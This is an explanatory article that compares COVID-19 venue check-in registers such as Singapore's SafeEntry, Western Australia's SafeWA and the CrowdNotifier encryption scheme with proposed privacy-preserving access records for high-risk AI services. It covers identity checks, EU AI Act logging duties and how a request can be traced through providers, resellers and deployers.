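# Pandemic venue check-in registers as a precedent for privacy-preserving records of access to high-risk AI services

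## Venue check-in registers and AI access records

A check-in register records who entered which venue and when, so that health officials can trace the contacts of an infected visitor. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments introduced registers for shops, offices and restaurants. The best known is Singapore's SafeEntry. Since 2023, AI policy researchers have proposed similar records for powerful AI systems, so that investigators can trace a harmful incident to whoever was using the system at the time. These records would mostly serve to find the person responsible for a harm, whereas venue registers mostly served to warn people who had been exposed to the virus.

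### Contact tracing, registers and proximity apps

Contact tracing means finding the people whom a patient may have infected and telling them to test or isolate before they pass the disease on. A tracer starts by asking the patient where they have been and with whom. Patients can usually name their family and colleagues, but not strangers who sat near them in a restaurant. With a venue register, the tracer can look up the restaurant and the hour and get a list of everyone who checked in around then.

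Phones running a Bluetooth proximity app exchange short-range radio signals and store a record of each other, so a tracer can learn who was near whom without learning where they were. A check-in register records which venue people visited but not how close they came to each other. Two people can appear in the register for the same shopping centre on the same afternoon even if they were three floors apart. Singapore ran one system of each kind. In MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), the government described its app, TraceTogether, as a collector of proximity data and SafeEntry as the digital equivalent of a visitor log. The two systems were later linked, because from May 2021 people had to check in at venues with the TraceTogether app or its token.

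SafeEntry began in late April 2020, during Singapore's first lockdown, when officers started limiting entry to some buildings and visitors had to scan an identity card at the door. In May 2020 the government extended it to most places open to the public. That September it added a website where people could check their own SafeEntry records against the movements of confirmed cases. In February 2021, after a controversy over police access, the government put forward a bill to limit police use of the data to serious offences. From 26 April 2022, check-ins were required only at nightlife venues with dancing and at large events, with a threshold of 500 participants. On 9 February 2023 the authorities announced that they no longer needed the system and had deleted the data from their servers.

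### What an AI access record would hold

An access record states that a given user or account used a given AI service at a given time. A typical entry might list account 20417, the name of the service, and 14:05 on 3 March. It leaves out the user's prompts and the system's outputs. A content log stores these, which makes it far more intrusive, as a recording of a medical consultation is more intrusive than the clinic's visitors' book.

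AI companies already hold most of the raw material for access records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys what four large vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) document about their services. All four meter every request, mainly by counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and all four can tie requests to an authenticated account. A usage record with an account number and a time is nearly an access record. Ansari distinguishes this from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a duty taken from banking law to verify a customer's identity and keep proof of it. A vendor can know which account sent a request without knowing which person was behind it.

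Much of the literature on AI logging concerns content. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses "activity logs" for AI agents, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with limited supervision. It defines these logs as records of certain inputs and outputs, ranging in detail from summaries to everything the agent did. It notes that more detail helps investigators more but also reduces privacy more. A record of access alone contains less detail than any of these logs.

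Access records alone are of limited use when a service is busy. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) studies cases in which a victim can see what an agent is doing, such as sending scam messages or flooding a website with requests, but cannot tell whose agent it is. The company hosting the model has logs that would identify the owner, but it is serving many sessions at once, and an outside complaint does not show which session is responsible. The paper proposes that an authorised body place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search a narrow window of its logs for that content. This search requires a log of what went into the model. A company with only access records could list every account active in that window, but could not tell which one was running the agent.

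A restaurant register had the same weakness, but a restaurant holds only a few dozen people. Access records should therefore be most informative for services with few users. When Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for general release, it first opened it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). An entry in such a service's access records would greatly narrow an inquiry.

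### Provider, deployer and user

When a hospital gives its staff a chatbot built on another company's model, the company that developed the model and put it on the market is the provider (much of the literature says "developer"). The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its own staff or customers. A nurse who types a question into the chatbot is the user.

The nurse logs in with a hospital password, and the hospital's software forwards the question to the provider's servers under the hospital's account. The provider can therefore record that the hospital used the model at 14:05, but only the hospital can record that the nurse did. If the hospital sends all its traffic under a single account without identifying individual staff, the provider could not name the nurse even under a court order. Chocron and colleagues include the same limit in their model of the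 problem, in which the vendor sees only what crosses its interface and not the software, tools or people on the other side.

Sometimes the chain between model provider and user is longer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case in which one deployer runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to the user, but leaves that complication to future work. An ordinary example is a hospital that buys its chatbot from a software firm, which in turn rents the model. An investigator would then have to join three sets of records. The chain can also be shorter. Someone who uses OpenAI's own chat application deals with a company that is both provider and deployer and knows the account directly.

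### The corresponding roles

The AI proposals are based on models from banking, aviation and telecommunications. No established literature compares AI access records with venue registers, so the pairings in this table are inferences from how the two kinds of record work.

| Check-in register | AI access record | Where the match loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | User | A visitor is one person at a door. Several people, or a program, may share one user account. |
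| Venue | Deployer | Visitors pass through the venue itself. Requests pass on from the deployer to a provider that may not know the user. |
| Infection | Incident | Tracers knew roughly when a patient was infectious. An incident may come to light long after the use that led to it. |
| Contact tracer | Investigator | The tracer wants to reach everyone on the list. The investigator wants one name from it. |

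The last row has the largest consequences. A visitor who checked in under a true name would be warned if the person at the next table fell ill. Someone who plans to misuse an AI service gains nothing from an honest entry and has good reason to avoid making one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which presents a design for tracing agents within a national identity system in China, lists one such adversary, an instigator who pays or coerces a real person to register the agent. A lawful trace then works correctly but identifies that person instead of the instigator.

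Disclosure also affects the people in the record differently. A contact tracer who pulled sixty names from a restaurant's register gave those people advice, but an investigator who pulls sixty accounts from an AI access record draws all the holders into an inquiry, even though at least fifty-nine may have done nothing wrong. The disclosure benefits the victim, who is usually not in the record. In the Chinese design, a defrauded person cannot privately find out who was behind an agent and must rely on the authorities to run a trace. The design also treats an overreaching tracing authority as an adversary, and an AI register would need that precaution at least as much as restaurant registers did.

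### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Here, a high-risk AI service is one whose misuse could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. The phrase has a narrower legal meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where it depends mainly on what a system is used for. Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or sorts emergency patients by urgency can fall into the Act's high-risk category because its errors can harm the people it assesses, even though few criminals would have any use for it.

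Any overlap between the two categories is coincidental. The hospital's chatbot may be legally high-risk if it triages emergency patients, yet useless to an attacker. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills is dangerous because an attacker could use it, whatever its legal class. The Act has a separate "systemic risk" category for the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari points out that this threshold concerns the model's training and attaches no duty to its later use.

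### Where the AI proposals come from

The idea of recording who uses powerful AI was first proposed for companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these companies to identify any customer who buys enough computing to train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The computing company would verify the customer firm and its owners, report those that match a high-risk profile, and keep records of access granted or refused "to aid in investigations". It would not need to see the customer's code or data, so the scheme separates access records from content logs, though Egan and Heim do not use those terms.

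They took the scheme from banking, where they acknowledge it worked badly at first. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, which suggests that requiring records does little until somebody checks that they exist.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the proposal by giving computing companies four functions: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Record-keeping is the passive function, in which the company stores high-level information about its customers and hands it over only when the law requires. They list "post-incident attributions and forensics" among its purposes, or finding out who was responsible for a harm and what went wrong. They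 compare these records with those that banks and telephone companies keep for law enforcement.

Neither paper covers people who use a finished chatbot. Egan and Heim consider the computing used to train models, but not the computing used to run them. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they say the same functions could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. This restriction made the privacy problem much easier because the customers were a small number of large companies. Data protection law mainly concerns individuals, such as the nurse named in an access record for the hospital's chatbot.

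Work on AI agents extended the focus from computing customers to users. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues argued that enforcers will need a way to identify anyone who causes harm with an agent. They presented agent identifiers and activity logs as options to study, but did not call for immediate adoption. The companion proposal on IDs, also by Chan and colleagues, would give each running instance of a system, roughly each chat session, its own identifier. The user's identity could be attached in high-stakes settings, perhaps in a form that only government authorities could read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the link between an agent and a legal identity "identity binding" and stresses that it need not be public.

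ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reported that the Biden administration had proposed KYC rules for US cloud companies to find out whether foreign customers were training AI models in American data centres. Executive Order 14110, which had called for such checks, is no longer in force. Research proposals, meanwhile, became more demanding. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies log all access under unique user identities and that regulators inspect the logs.

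AI companies have started checking identities. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with an identity document before using its advanced models through its programming interface, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows it to ask for a passport or driver's licence, though a spokesperson said this concerned a small subset of accounts the company had flagged.

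A provider may not know its users' nationality, as an episode in June 2026 showed. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company then cut off every customer. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and its access controls could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens. Before the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The order was an export control, not a way to trace an incident, but it led Anthropic to change its policy so that it could collect more data about its users.

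According to Ansari, nobody had worked out as of September 2026 how KYC should operate for the everyday use of models. KYC for training deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while everyday use involves a great many small requests, many of them from other programs. Ansari rates account identification and request tracing as deployable now, but the rating means only that the technology is in commercial use. Tested against twelve combinations of adversary and skill, it was adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two, and the other six did not apply. Everyday KYC also raises greater privacy concerns, because it records individual users' queries rather than training runs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that logging user identifiers for accountability may itself become a form of surveillance, and lists privacy-preserving logging among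 the unsolved research problems.

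## Who must be recorded and how they are identified

How much a register intrudes on people depends partly on whom it covers and how firmly it ties each entry to a person. Singapore tied SafeEntry check-ins to national identity numbers, while Western Australia let visitors write their own name and phone number on paper. AI companies fall between the two. They know which account sent each request but have checked identity documents for only some account holders.

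### Checking in with SafeEntry

In 2020, visitors to a Singapore shopping centre could check in by having staff scan the barcode on their identity card or by scanning a QR code at the entrance with their phone. Each venue had its own QR code, which identified the place, while the visitor's details came through the phone. An ordinary barcode app opened a web form for the visitor to fill in, whereas Singpass, the government's digital identity app, already held the visitor's details. The TraceTogether app could also scan the code. Later, people without a smartphone could use a TraceTogether token, a small device with its own barcode. Staff scanned the barcode, or the holder tapped the token against a reader.

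Each entry recorded the visitor's name, identity number and mobile number, along with the venue and time of arrival. The authorities encouraged visitors to check out but did not require it. If a patient reached a food court at 12:40, someone who had checked in at noon might already have left, or might have sat at the next table for half an hour. Without a check-out time, the tracer could not tell which and would have to call that person either way.

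SafeEntry covered workplaces as well as shops and restaurants. According to *Advisories on Collection of Personal Data for COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2022), issued by Singapore's privacy regulator, PDPC, employers had to use the system for staff entering offices, factories and educational institutes. A factory worker could not avoid the register by staying home, as a diner could. Organisations did not need consent, because Singapore's data protection law lets them collect personal data without it in an emergency that threatens life or health. PDPC supplied a notice that businesses could use to tell visitors about the collection.

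Venues did little of the recording themselves, and PDPC told them they did not need to keep a separate list. Its security advice dealt mostly with the check-in device. Venues were to reserve a phone or tablet for check-ins, keep it free of apps that could record the screen, and turn off autofill so that one visitor could not see what the last one had typed. Staff also had to check the posted QR codes for tampering, because someone could paste a different code over the venue's own to log visitors at the wrong address or send them to a fake website.

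### The move to TraceTogether-only check-in

In April 2021 the government announced that people would have to check in with the TraceTogether app or token from 1 June, then brought the date forward to 17 May because cases were rising. People could no longer check in with Singpass or ordinary barcode apps, and venues could freely accept identity cards only until 31 May.

Everyone who checked in with the app or token was also carrying a proximity device, so tracers could now combine check-in records with proximity data. A tracer could start with everyone who had been in a shopping centre that afternoon, then use the patient's proximity data to see which of them had been nearby.

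From 1 June, staff could still scan a card or type in an identity or passport number in four situations: the visitor was in Singapore for a short stay and could not use the app, the app would not check in with the venue's code, the visitor's phone battery had run out, or the visitor's trouble with checking in was seriously inconveniencing other customers. Venues decided whether to allow this, so a person with a flat battery had no right to enter with an identity card. Visitors had to give an official number in all four situations, so nobody could use the exceptions to enter anonymously.

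Staff could ask to see the check-in pass, the screen that confirmed a successful check-in, but could not demand to see anything else in the app unless pandemic rules required it. From 22 November 2021, restaurants could seat groups of up to five if everyone was fully vaccinated, and the rules required them to verify this, by default with the same app used for check-ins. Restaurant staff now had to decide whom to admit as well as record who came in. PDPC still barred them from asking for a customer's check-in history, and told restaurants not to save vaccination data in their own databases.

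### Western Australia's looser register

Western Australia launched its register in November 2020 and asked for much less proof. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) describes three ways to check in: the state's SafeWA app, a venue's own QR app, or a paper list. SafeWA stored the user's name, email address and phone number, and the place, date and time of each check-in. After an update, it could also store similar details about people accompanying the user. It did not store an official identity number.

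Check-in was voluntary for the first ten days. From 5 December 2020, certain venues had to ask for the information, and visitors had to give it before they could enter. The police commissioner, who was also the state's emergency coordinator, issued the order. Anyone who refused risked a fine of up to A$50,000 or up to 12 months in prison, and anyone who gave false information could also be fined A$50,000. By mid-2021 police had not fined anybody.

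Self-declared details were good enough for contact tracing. A tracer with a working phone number could warn a visitor even if the name beside it was misspelt or invented. An investigator looking for an attacker cannot use an invented name, and a phone number helps only if the phone company knows who owns it. SafeEntry is therefore the closer model for identifying users in AI access records, although it is more intrusive. SafeWA could record the details of a user's companions, but the other users of a shared AI account usually leave no name.

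### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but most of these logs need not show who used the system. Article 12 requires providers to build these systems so that they can record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot when a system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use.

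According to *Record-keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide to putting these rules into practice, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The engineering tools that the guide matches to Article 12 mostly concern the system itself, such as drift detection, which shows whether a system's inputs or behaviour are changing over time. Suppose a hospital's triage software starts to underrate chest pain in younger patients. To find the fault, engineers need the software version, the patients' data and the urgency scores, but not the name of the nurse who entered the data.

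The Act lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on security cameras with a watchlist. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and which people verified the results. The start and end times resemble a SafeEntry check-in and check-out. But the log identifies the people who verified the results, and someone else may have run the search. It also contains the matching images, so it is partly a content log.

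Research on audit trails for AI has a similar focus. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident history of each AI system, covering both technical changes and the decisions behind them. In one scenario, a health system notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up care, often after clinicians used an AI assistant to draft the visit notes. The safety team needs to know which version of the assistant was running, how the assistant's settings had changed, and who approved its wider use. Most of the names in such a trail would belong to people who built or approved the AI system.

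Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to do the same. Each must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", normally for at least six months. If the triage software runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the whole event log while the hospital holds only its own list of staff logins, and neither article requires them to combine the two. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, so the nurses would at least know about the system.

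These logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

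Even then, a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills will fall under Article 12 only if someone builds it into a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories.

### Identity rules in the United States and China

In January 2024, the US proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies. A year later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the proposal partly relied. Even if the rule took effect, it would not let a cloud company identify the people using a chatbot that one of its customers had built.

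The export-control order of June 2026 put more direct pressure on AI companies to identify individuals. DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to assess whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

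Like Singapore's vaccination rule, the order made access depend on a fact about the person, in this case nationality. Checking nationality takes different evidence from checking a name. A passport shows nationality but most US driver's licences do not, so a company could verify a user's name from a licence and still not know whether the order applied to that user.

China already requires identity checks for many AI services. Rules in force since January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. A provider must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish content on its service. Chinese phone companies register SIM cards to named people, so even a mobile number can identify a person. Like SafeEntry, these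 checks rely on an identity that the state has already established.

### What AI companies check

All four vendors in Ansari's survey offer some form of "authenticated account identity and request tracing". Ansari uses this term to mean that the vendor verifies who each customer is, keeps request logs that it can link to that customer, and gives regulators or auditors access to the logs under documented procedures. Regulators can then follow up on a particular use without relying on the vendor to judge which uses are worrying. Ansari notes that this falls short of full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

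In practice, providers do much of this identification through account systems. Amazon uses its cloud business's access-management system, and OpenAI's administrative tools cover an organisation's users, projects and API keys. An API key is a secret string that software sends with each request to show which account it belongs to, so anyone who has the string looks like the same customer. Some logging is optional. Google always records administrative activity on its cloud platform, but customers must turn on logging of data access separately.

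Anthropic goes further and asks some users for official documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a person may have to present a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The company does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital licences. Its privacy policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, says the data may include facial geometry templates, measurements that software uses to compare faces. An outside firm, Persona, holds the document images and selfies.

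A user without a camera phone may struggle with this process. Singapore offered the TraceTogether token to people without a smartphone, and staff could type in a number when other methods failed. Anthropic lets people retry and offers a help form, but its instructions don't mention an alternative device.

The July 2026 policy also leaves out a large group of users. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), the changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to its business plans or the platform developers use to build products with Claude. A nurse using the hospital's chatbot would normally fall outside the policy.

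Venue registers recorded everyone at each visit, whereas Anthropic asks only some consumers for identity documents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Users who pass the check then log in as before, so if they later share their password, the account still carries the verified name even when someone else is using it. If an attacker's account never raises suspicion, the company may know its owner only by an email address. Targeted checks spare most users from handing over a passport, but they cannot guarantee a verified name for every entry in a register.

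OpenAI's document checks can show that a real person vouched for an organisation, but not which of the organisation's employees or customers sent a later request.

Companies are more selective with the models they consider most dangerous. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because of their hacking skills (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). According to Ansari, Google has a separate tier of abuse monitoring for certain models, including Mythos and Fable, in areas where the same skills have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI announced a special-access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, and said it would assess life-science customers' biosafety and security controls before granting them less restricted access.

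### Following a request through a reseller

Suppose the hospital buys access to a model from a cloud platform that resells several companies' models, as Amazon's Bedrock does. Someone logged in as a nurse uses the hospital's chatbot to write software that later damages a power company's network. Three organisations have handled the request, and each can record different information about it.

| Organisation | What it can record | Whom this identifies |
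|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | Staff login, workstation and time | The nurse, if nobody else uses the login |
| Cloud platform (reseller) | Hospital's account, API key, model and time | The hospital |
| Model developer (provider) | Platform's account, model and time | The platform, unless it passes on a code for the hospital |

An investigator who starts with the provider has to work back from the bottom row. The provider can confirm that the platform sent a request at 14:05, but a busy platform might send 600 requests a second. If the two companies' clocks could differ by up to a second in either direction, the provider's entry could match about 1,200 of the platform's, so the investigator could not identify the hospital from the time alone.

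The companies could avoid this problem by giving each request a shared number that each company stores with its own entries. Ojewale and colleagues recommend shared identifiers and common formats for audit trails because no single organisation controls a language model from training to use. Their trails mainly cover changes to the system, but records of its users also have to be linked across the same companies.

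The records can still fail to show who made a request. If the hospital's software sends everything under one API key and keeps no log of its own, the request can be traced only to the hospital. Nurses on a busy ward may share a login, which narrows the request only to everyone on that shift. If a thief used the nurse's password, the records would be complete but would identify the wrong person. If a scheduled program sent the request with nobody at the keyboard, the hospital could at most find out who had set the program up.

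The EU AI Act would not close all these gaps even if the chatbot counted as high-risk. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs, but a reseller may be neither. It may instead be a distributor, which makes a system available without having developed it and has no such duty under those articles. If the reselling platform kept no customer-level log, the provider and the hospital could both comply and still be unable to match their entries.

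SafeEntry did not have this problem because one government system recorded the person and the place in the same entry. Western Australia's paper lists were closer to the AI case, since a tracer had to get the names from each venue. But a café dealt directly with its visitors, while the model's provider may never have heard of the hospital.

### A minimal access record

An access record for such a chain needs only a few fields. The fields proposed below are based on the venue registers and the hospital example. Each entry covers a session (a period of continuous use), because a separate entry for every request would show the nurse's working habits minute by minute. The middle column shows what the hospital would store.

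| Field | Hospital's entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Session number | S-7731 | Each organisation can find the matching entry in its own records |
| Start and end | 3 March, 14:02 to 14:19 UTC | Investigators can rule out people who were not using the service at the time |
| Model and version | General-purpose model, version 5.1 | Investigators can check whether the model was capable of the suspected misuse |
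| User or customer code | N-118 | The entry points to one account without giving a name |
| Next organisation | Cloud platform, account H-40 | Investigators know where the request went |
| Identity check | Staff login, identity checked by employer | Investigators know how far to trust the link to a person |
| Person or program | Person | Investigators know whether to look for a user or for whoever set up a program |

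The hospital's software would create the session number and attach it to each request. The platform and provider would store the same number beside their own customer codes. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed for running instances of an AI system could serve this purpose.

The register needs an identity-check field because records of very different quality can look the same. "N-118" might stand for an employee whose passport the hospital inspected, or for an account that someone opened with an invented name. Unlike Western Australia's contact tracers, Singapore's could assume that an entry was linked to an official number. An AI register that combines records from many companies would contain both kinds of entry, and investigators would need a way to tell them apart.

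The record includes the name of the model but not of the product built on it. Morris and Bunn point out that a check-in at a medical facility or religious venue can reveal sensitive facts about a visitor. The name of a counselling chatbot would reveal similar facts about a user. An investigator who needs to know the product can ask the deployer after tracing the record to it.

The record should also leave out identity documents, face scans, nationality, prompts and outputs. The employer or verification company can keep the documents and scans, since investigators need them only after finding the right account. Nationality does not help show who caused an incident, although an export-control order might require a company to store it elsewhere. Including prompts and outputs would make the record a log of content as well as access.

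Whether to record network addresses is harder to decide. A login from abroad during the nurse's shift could expose a stolen password, but the same data would show roughly where honest users were each time they logged in. The provider would often see only the address of the platform's servers and learn nothing about the user from it. The hospital can keep user addresses in its ordinary security logs, so the shared record does not need them.

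Once the provider knows to look for S-7731, it can find the session under the platform's account. The platform can find it under the hospital's account, and the hospital can find it under the code N-118. Only the hospital's staff records link that code to a nurse, and the hospital would still have to establish whether the nurse was using the login.

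## Where check-in records were stored and who could read them

A check-in register can keep its entries at the venue, on a central server or on visitors' own phones. *CrowdNotifier* (Lueks, Gürses and colleagues, 2021) sorts the pandemic's systems into these three types, compares how easily someone could abuse each one, and presents a new phone-based system with more advanced encryption.

### Paper lists, central servers and phones

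A paper list stays at the venue until a patient reports having been there. The health authority then asks the owner for the list and phones the people on it. While the list is at the venue, anyone who handles it can read the names and phone numbers, so a waiter could look up a customer's number. The authority could also misuse a list by ordering one person on it to quarantine without good reason. To do the same to everyone who attended a particular meeting, it would need the owner to hand over the names.

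Singapore's SafeEntry sent check-ins from every venue to a government server, so tracers could follow one person across the city as well as list one restaurant's customers. Smart Nation Singapore's *Factsheet on Digital Contact Tracing Tools* says tracers used the data to map patients' activities and jog their memories. According to an infographic from the same agency, the government encrypted the records and only authorised officers could decrypt them. Encryption of this kind protects the records from a thief who copies the server's disks, but not from an authorised officer who misuses them.

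Lueks and colleagues judged central registers the easiest to abuse. Officials could single out one person, or quarantine all of a bar's customers without involving its owner. After the emergency, the records would remain until the operator chose to delete them.

New Zealand's NZ COVID Tracer and the UK's NHS COVID-19 app kept the record on the visitor's phone. A venue registered with a central service and received a QR code to display, and each visitor's phone saved the identifier in that code. When the health authority learned of an infected visitor, it sent the venue's identifier to every phone running the app, and each phone checked its own list. The UK's health department, DHSC, told users in its *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice* (2020) that check-ins would stay on the phone for 21 days and that nobody else would receive them. In its privacy assessment, *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020),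 it said the system would disguise the identifiers it sent out to obscure the location.

The authority never learned which phones had shown a warning, so it could not target an individual. It could still alert everyone who had been to a given venue, because it could send out an identifier without anyone else's agreement. The phone was another weak point, because a controlling partner could scan the code on a clinic's door and then look for the same identifier in the other person's phone.

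The table condenses the comparison by Lueks and colleagues. It omits three requirements that no system clearly failed, such as hiding who had tested positive.

| Requirement | Paper list | Central server | Phone (UK, New Zealand) | CrowdNotifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No central party collects visitors' personal data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The venue collects no personal data | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
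| Someone who takes the phone cannot confirm past visits | Yes | Yes | Only with changes | Yes |
| Someone who visited on another day cannot learn of an infection there | Yes | Yes | Only with changes | Only with changes |
| The system needs no central database of venues | Yes | No | Only with changes | Yes |
| The authority cannot target one person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The authority cannot target a venue's visitors without the owner's help | Yes | No | No | Yes |
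| The system stops working once people stop using it | Yes | No | Only with changes | Yes |

CrowdNotifier does best in a comparison that its own designers drew up. They assumed that the only purpose was to warn people, and stated that nobody needed to learn who was warned. An AI access record exists to identify someone, so it would fail some of their requirements by design.

### How CrowdNotifier works

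Suppose a café adopts CrowdNotifier. The owner's computer creates two QR codes without contacting any server. The entry code contains the café's name, its address and a public key, and the owner puts it on the door or the tables. The tracing code contains the matching private key, so the owner locks it in a drawer.

A visitor scans the entry code, sees the café's name on the screen and confirms the check-in. The phone does not need an internet connection. Once it has the departure time, for example from the visitor's answer to a reminder, it encrypts the arrival and departure times and saves them. It makes a separate record for each hour the visit overlapped. Nobody who reads a record can tell which venue's key the phone used. Visitors without the app write their details on a paper list.

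Suppose a patient tells a contact tracer that they were in the café from 14:10 to 15:30 on 3 March. The tracer asks the owner for the paper list and for the keys to the hours starting at 14:00 and 15:00. The owner scans the tracing code, and a web page running on the owner's computer derives the two keys and uploads them. A health official checks that the keys belong to that café and those hours, then approves them for publication.

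Every phone with the app regularly downloads the new keys and tries them on its records from that day. If a key opens a record, the phone compares the visitor's times with the patient's and shows a warning if they overlap. A visitor who left at 14:05 gets no warning if the patient arrived later, even though the 14:00 key opens the visitor's record. Neither the café nor the health authority finds out who received a warning.

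The health authority and the owner must therefore act together to alert the café's visitors. Lueks, Gasser and Troncoso also specified a variant that uses records uploaded by patients and does not need the owner. They acknowledged that this variant is easier to abuse, because the health authority can trigger warnings for a venue by itself.

### Identity-based encryption

Ordinary public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. The same private key opens every message locked with that public key, so anyone given the private key to read one message can read them all.

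CrowdNotifier uses identity-based encryption to avoid this problem. The owner has a master public key and a master private key. To lock a message, the sender combines the master public key with a piece of text called the identity, such as an email address. The owner can use the master private key to derive a smaller key that opens only messages locked to that text. In CrowdNotifier, the text stands for a venue and an hour, so a café owner can give away the key for 14:00 on 3 March without exposing records from any other hour.

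Lueks and colleagues use a slightly modified version of a scheme by Boneh and Franklin. The scheme relies on a pairing, a function $e$ that combines elements of two mathematical groups so that exponents multiply: $e(a^x, b^y) = e(a, b)^{xy}$. The owner chooses a random number $s$ as the master private key and publishes $g_2^s$ as the master public key, where $g_2$ is a fixed, public group element. Nobody has a practical way to work out $s$ from $g_2^s$. The key for an identity $id$ is $H_1(id)^s$, where $H_1$ is a hash function that turns text into a group element.

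To encrypt a record, the phone picks a new number $r$ for each record and stores $g_2^r$ unencrypted. It then computes $e(H_1(id), g_2^s)^r$ and uses the result to mask the one-time key that encrypts the visitor's times. Someone with the right hour's key can compute $e(H_1(id)^s, g_2^r)$ and remove the mask, because both expressions equal $e(H_1(id), g_2)^{rs}$. The key for a different hour is based on a different hash, so it gives a different result and can't decrypt the record.

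CrowdNotifier builds six operations on this scheme:

| Operation | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Setup}(1^\ell) \to pp$ | Health authority | Public parameters for security level $\ell$, which all the other operations use |
| $\mathrm{GenCode}(info) \to (ent, \pi_{ent}, mtr)$ | Venue owner | The contents of the entry code ($ent$, $\pi_{ent}$) and of the tracing code ($mtr$) |
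| $\mathrm{Scan}(ent, \pi_{ent}, info, cnt, aux) \to rec$ | Visitor's phone | An encrypted record for time slot $cnt$, holding the arrival and departure times $aux$ |
| $\mathrm{GenTrace}(mtr, cnt) \to (tr, \pi_{tr})$ | Venue owner | The key for slot $cnt$ and a proof that it is the right one |
| $\mathrm{VerifyTrace}(info, cnt, tr, \pi_{tr}) \to \top$ or $\bot$ | Health authority | Acceptance ($\top$) or rejection ($\bot$) of the key |
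| $\mathrm{Match}(rec, tr) \to aux$ or $\bot$ | Visitor's phone | The visitor's times if the key fits, otherwise $\bot$ |

Here $info$ is the venue's name and address. The phone computes the identity as

$$id = H(H(info \parallel nonce_1) \parallel cnt \parallel nonce_2)$$

where $H$ is another hash function, $\parallel$ joins strings together, and the nonces are two random strings in the entry code. Someone who has never scanned the café's code does not know the nonces. They cannot compute $id$ from the café's name and the hour, so the published key does not reveal to them which venue had the infection. A person who has scanned the code can work it out, even if they were there on a different day, which is why CrowdNotifier does not fully meet the fourth requirement in the comparison.

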